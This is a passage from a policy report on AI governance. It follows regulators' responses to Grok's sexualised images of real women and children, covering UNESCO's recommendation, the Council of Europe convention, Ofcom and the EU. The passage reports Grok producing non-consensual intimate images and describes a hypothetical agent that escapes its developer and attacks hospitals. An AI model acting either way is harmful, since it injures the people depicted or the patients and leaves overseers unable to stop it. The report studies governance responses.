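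But they were defending the freedom to decide for themselves what control means. Russia wants each state to choose its own methods, and Turkey stated for the record that the text created no new legal standards. The United States has argued that human judgement and control are useful guidance but not an existing legal requirement. The talks have therefore narrowed disagreement about principles much more than disagreement about obligations. Two more years under the same rule seem unlikely to change this unless Russia and the United States change their positions first.

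The agreed wording could still be useful elsewhere. Supporters of a ban on landmines negotiated their own treaty in 1997, and others did the same for cluster munitions in 2008. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could do likewise, or go through the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough. But the United States, Russia and China never joined either treaty, and five European countries that border Russia have recently left the landmine treaty. A treaty on autonomous weapons might also bind mainly the countries least likely to build them.

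Just Security suggests that a new UN process could attract the United States and Russia by promising to make decisions by consensus, which would let either country block an outcome, as it can in Geneva.

A duty to warn the other side about an error might be easier to agree by consensus than a ban, because it would not take away anyone's weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted something similar for nuclear accidents in 1971. The experts' draft of December 2025 provided only for internal mechanisms to investigate and report incidents that might break humanitarian law. The instrument that the experts are due to develop by 2028 could include a duty to notify the other side.

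## UNESCO's AI ethics recommendation and the response to Grok's sexualised images

Governments at UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, have treated AI mainly as an ethical problem, and in 2021 they adopted a recommendation on AI ethics. A little over four years later, people used Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to create sexualised images of real women and children, and posted large numbers of them on the social network X. Several governments acted within days, using national laws unrelated to UNESCO.

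### What UNESCO asks of states

UNESCO's 193 member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021, a year before the release of ChatGPT. A recommendation is weaker than a treaty. UNESCO expects states to apply it through their own laws and to report on their progress every four years, but it cannot penalise a state that does neither.

The recommendation sets out ten principles, including safety, privacy, human oversight and accountability, and eleven policy areas where states should apply them. Under it, nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, and a human should make the final determination when a decision may be irreversible or a matter of life and death. States must also protect the safety and integrity of women and girls throughout the life of an AI system, which covers a tool that publicly posts sexualised images of them.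 But the duty falls on states, so it binds a company like xAI only if a government turns it into law.

The United States did not belong to UNESCO when the member states adopted the Recommendation. It rejoined in 2023 and is due to leave again at the end of December 2026.

UNESCO has developed two tools to help states apply the recommendation. With the first, the Readiness Assessment Methodology, a national team and an independent expert assess a whole country by answering questions about its laws, society, economy, research and technical infrastructure, such as whether it has a data protection authority and how many people are online. The result is a public report with recommendations. By 2025, more than 70 countries had started or finished an assessment, according to UNESCO.

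The Ethical Impact Assessment examines a single AI system and is meant mainly for public bodies that want to buy one. The buyer works through who might be harmed, whether a less intrusive method would do, and how people could challenge the result. A careful team assessing an image editor on a social network would soon have asked what happens when somebody uploads a stranger's photograph. No government had to ask that about Grok, because X added Grok to its own service. No comparable public count exists of the states that have used this second tool.

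Indonesia completed its UNESCO readiness assessment in 2024, and in January 2026 it became the first country to block Grok. Its communications ministry already had the power to block online services that carry pornography, and had used it for years, so UNESCO shouldn't get credit for the block. An assessment can reveal that a country lacks such a power but can't supply it.

### The Riyadh forum and the Council of Europe's convention

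UNESCO holds a Global Forum on the Ethics of AI to help states carry out the Recommendation. Czechia, Slovenia and Thailand hosted the first three, according to Arab News' *Riyadh to host 4th global forum on AI ethics* (2026). Saudi Arabia hosted the fourth in September 2026, with 200 speakers from abroad and 60 ministers and heads of delegation.

Xinhua's *UNESCO's AI ethics forum opens in Riyadh, calls for practical governance* (2026) quotes UNESCO's deputy director-general, Åsa Regnér, telling the opening session that "governance struggles to keep pace" with AI. She wanted the forum to work out how to put ethical principles into practice. Abdullah Alghamdi, the head of the Saudi data and AI authority, called for common principles that each country would adapt to its own priorities and culture. That approach leaves each government to decide how much of the Recommendation to apply. The forum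 is not known to have produced any new obligation or a procedure for emergencies.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, has gone further by writing a treaty. Its Framework Convention on AI opened for signature in September 2024, and the EU, Britain and the United States signed on the first day. States that ratify it must make sure AI use respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They have to assess and reduce risks, give people a way to complain, and consider whether to ban some uses. These duties apply fully to public authorities, but each state may choose whether to apply the convention's rules to private companies or take other measures.

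The convention excludes national defence, and also research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights.

The convention cannot take effect until five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. None had done so by late 2025, so it was not in force when the Grok images spread. It is unclear whether enough have ratified it since.

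### What happened with Grok

X users could reply to somebody's photograph and tell Grok to put the person in a bikini or remove their clothes. Grok then posted the altered picture publicly, often under the original, where the person and their followers could see it.

The research group AI Forensics examined 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from 25 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. Computer Weekly reported that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and that 81% of those people appeared to be women. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more. That figure comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which estimated it from a sample of sexualised images that appeared to show children. It is therefore an estimate, not a minimum, and some of the images may fall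 outside the legal definition of abuse material.

Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, contacted X on the first Monday of January and gave it until that Friday to explain how it was protecting British users (Ofcom, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | Who | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 5 January | Ofcom | Contacts X and sets a deadline of 9 January |
| 9 January | X | Answers Ofcom; limits image tools on Grok's X account to paying users |
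| 10 January | Indonesia | Temporarily blocks Grok |
| 11 January | Malaysia | Restricts access to Grok |
| 12 January | Ofcom | Opens a formal investigation of X |
| 14 January | California's attorney general | Opens an investigation of xAI |
| By 15 January | X | Announces measures to stop the Grok account from making intimate images of people |
| 16 January | California's attorney general | Sends xAI a letter demanding that it stop |
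| 23 January | Malaysia | Restores access |
| 26 January | European Commission | Opens a formal investigation of X |
| 1 February | Indonesia | Restores access on conditions |
| 14 October | Ofcom | Reports that it has gathered its evidence and will now decide whether X complied |
| 2 December | European Union | Ban on AI systems that make such images starts to apply |

Indonesia imposed the first national block five days after Ofcom first contacted X. The people in the pictures had waited longer, since AI Forensics' sample starts 16 days before the block.

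Before Malaysia restricted Grok, its regulator sent notices to X and xAI and decided that their answers relied too much on users to report the abuse. Daily Sabah's *UK's Ofcom probes X over Grok's sexualized AI images* (2026) includes a photograph of the Grok website taken in Malaysia on 12 January, as the restriction was taking effect.

None of these authorities needed another country's agreement to act, and their aims differed. Indonesia and Malaysia wanted the images to stop, and lifted their blocks once the company had promised safeguards. Ofcom and the European Commission were trying to establish whether X had broken the law, which takes much longer.

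### What the company changed

X's first change, on 9 January, was a poor one because anyone willing to pay could still use the tool. The second addressed the problem more directly. X also introduced geoblocking, which stops users from making such images in places where they are illegal, according to RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images*. A woman's protection therefore depended partly on the law in the place where the person altering her photograph was located.

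The safeguards did not fully work either. CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content* reports that Reuters found Grok still made sexualised images of people, even when the user said the subject had not consented.

Ofcom got some changes that it had no clear power to order. Because of gaps in how Britain's Online Safety Act covers chatbots, it could not investigate the creation of illegal images in the separate Grok app. After talking to Ofcom, the company blocked the app from making or showing images of real people in revealing clothes. It later stopped users with British internet addresses from making or viewing pornography with the app's image tools. During its investigation, Ofcom also found that users could see some pornography on X without proving their age, and X fixed this.

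The threat of an investigation achieved more in its early months than any finding has. By 14 October, 275 days after opening the case, Ofcom had not issued even a provisional view. If it provisionally finds a breach, X may respond before the final decision. Ofcom could then fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it could ask a court to order internet providers to block the site or payment firms to withdraw from it. Ofcom promised in January to treat the case as its highest priority, but also to make it legally robust, and a company with X's resources would probably challenge any weak point in court.

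Britain's data protection regulator opened an investigation too, as CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* reports.

### The European investigation and the new ban

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced that the investigation would examine whether X had done this before adding Grok's functions to its service. The Paypers' *European Commission probes X over Grok under Digital Services Act* adds that the Commission is looking for a specific risk assessment from before the launch, and that the Irish media regulator is helping because X has its EU base in Ireland.

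Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok. X had rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X or a related system. She also argues that the Commission should stop platforms from choosing which of their services to assess. The reports make her case look strong, but there has been no decision yet on X's defence. On 3 December she described the investigation as still open. X's only known fine under this law, €120 million in December 2025, came before the Grok case.

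Meanwhile, the EU introduced a ban that Diario Libre's *Entra en vigor la prohibición de la UE contra los "deepfakes" sexualizados* (2026) links to the worldwide anger over Grok. Since 2 December 2026, nobody may sell, supply or use in the EU an AI system that makes child sexual abuse material, or sexually explicit or intimate images of real people without their consent. National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the ban, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*. Victims can complain to these bodies or go to court. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, more than twice the percentage for breaches of the rules on general-purpose models.

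The same day, the Commission asked Apple, Google and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps off their services. These requests can lead to fines but do not mean the companies have broken the law. App stores are a sensible place to start because an app's maker may be harder to find than Apple or Google.

The ban had little visible effect at first. Nine of the ten most popular "nudification" sites were still online on the afternoon of 2 December, according to research commissioned by Green members of the European Parliament. The tenth, which was subject to Estonian law, seemed to have gone. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that the ten sites had more than 38 million visits in October, over six million of them from the EU. One afternoon is too short to test the law, but the operators had known for months when the ban would start.

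Vergnolle asks whether the EU needed another rule when it had not yet enforced its existing one. Her doubt is fair about X, but the risk duties in the Digital Services Act cover only the largest platforms, and most undressing sites are small. Ofcom's trouble with the separate Grok app also shows why it is useful to regulate the tool as well as the platform that spreads its output. The ban is easier to apply to an app that advertises undressing people than to a general image tool that some users abuse. The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027.

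### Why regulators could act within days

First, the harm was visible to anyone. Grok posted the images publicly, so journalists and regulators could examine them and AI Forensics could count them without asking xAI for its records. The replies came from Grok's own account, so nobody had to establish whether an AI system was involved.

Existing law also applied. Sharing intimate images without consent was already a crime in Britain, and sexual images of children are illegal almost everywhere. Ofcom knew which company it was dealing with, what legal duties that company had towards British users and what procedure to follow, so it could open a case without waiting for parliament to define an AI incident.

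A government could also block access to Grok on its own territory. Users can get around a block with software that hides their location, and a block in Malaysia doesn't stop someone in Texas from altering a Malaysian woman's photograph. But a block takes effect quickly, and the company loses users, which gives it a reason to negotiate.

These conditions would only partly hold in the hospital case. Staff in Nairobi would see locked screens but no sign of an agent. If a loss of control begins inside a company's own test environment, outsiders may see nothing until it has spread.

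The law would help somewhat more, because breaking into a hospital's computers is a crime in most countries and the police could open a case the same morning. But they would then have to find a person who intended the break-in. Australia's proposed "failure to prevent" offence is meant to close this gap. Ofcom did not need to prove that anyone at X intended the images, because the Online Safety Act gives platforms a duty to prevent them. Few countries have given AI developers a similar duty to contain their agents.

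Blocking would fail almost completely. Kenya could block the developer's website within hours, but the agent would keep running on rented computers in Brazil and reaching victims who had never visited the site. Kenya could disconnect its own hospitals from the internet, which might save those the agent had not yet reached but would cut them off from laboratories and ambulances. Brazil would be better placed to act. Its Supreme Court had X blocked across the country for more than five weeks in 2024, so a Brazilian court might well order a cloud company to switch off some machines, if it could find out which ones the agent was using.

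Another advantage in the Grok case was that xAI controlled its product throughout. It could change what Grok would draw by changing the software, so regulators only had to give it a reason to. A developer that has lost control of an agent may want to stop it as much as the hospitals do. Fines and blocked websites would then put pressure on a developer that cannot comply.

The case is more encouraging for emergencies in which the developer can still act. In the Chilean pharmacy example, the harm came from an update that the Irish developer could withdraw. Chile could suspend the agent under its medicines law, and Peru and Spain could do the same before any of their own patients were hospitalised. Both countries would first have to learn about the doubled doses, however, and patients do not post their prescriptions in public the way X users post images.

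### What the UN did

No UN body is publicly known to have done more than issue statements in the Grok case. In February 2026 UNICEF, the UN's children's agency, called on governments to criminalise AI-generated sexual images of children and on developers to build in safeguards. UNESCO could point to its Recommendation but had no power to question X. The Scientific Panel had no members yet when Indonesia and Malaysia acted, and nobody is known to have asked the Security Council or the General Assembly to meet over the images. A meeting would have added little, because governments that wanted to act could already do so.

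A UN treaty from 2000 was more useful than UNESCO's recommendation. In this addition to the Convention on the Rights of the Child, more than 170 states, including the United States, have agreed to make child pornography a crime. The treaty defines it as a representation "by whatever means", which is broad enough to include images made by software that did not exist then. This is one reason regulators in very different countries could treat some of Grok's images as plainly illegal without first negotiating a common position.

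Adult women had less protection under international law. The UN's cybercrime convention, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, requires states to outlaw the sharing of intimate images without consent. But its definition seems to be written for real recordings of private moments, and may not cover a fake made from a holiday photograph. No comparable treaty covers an AI agent that its developer cannot stop.
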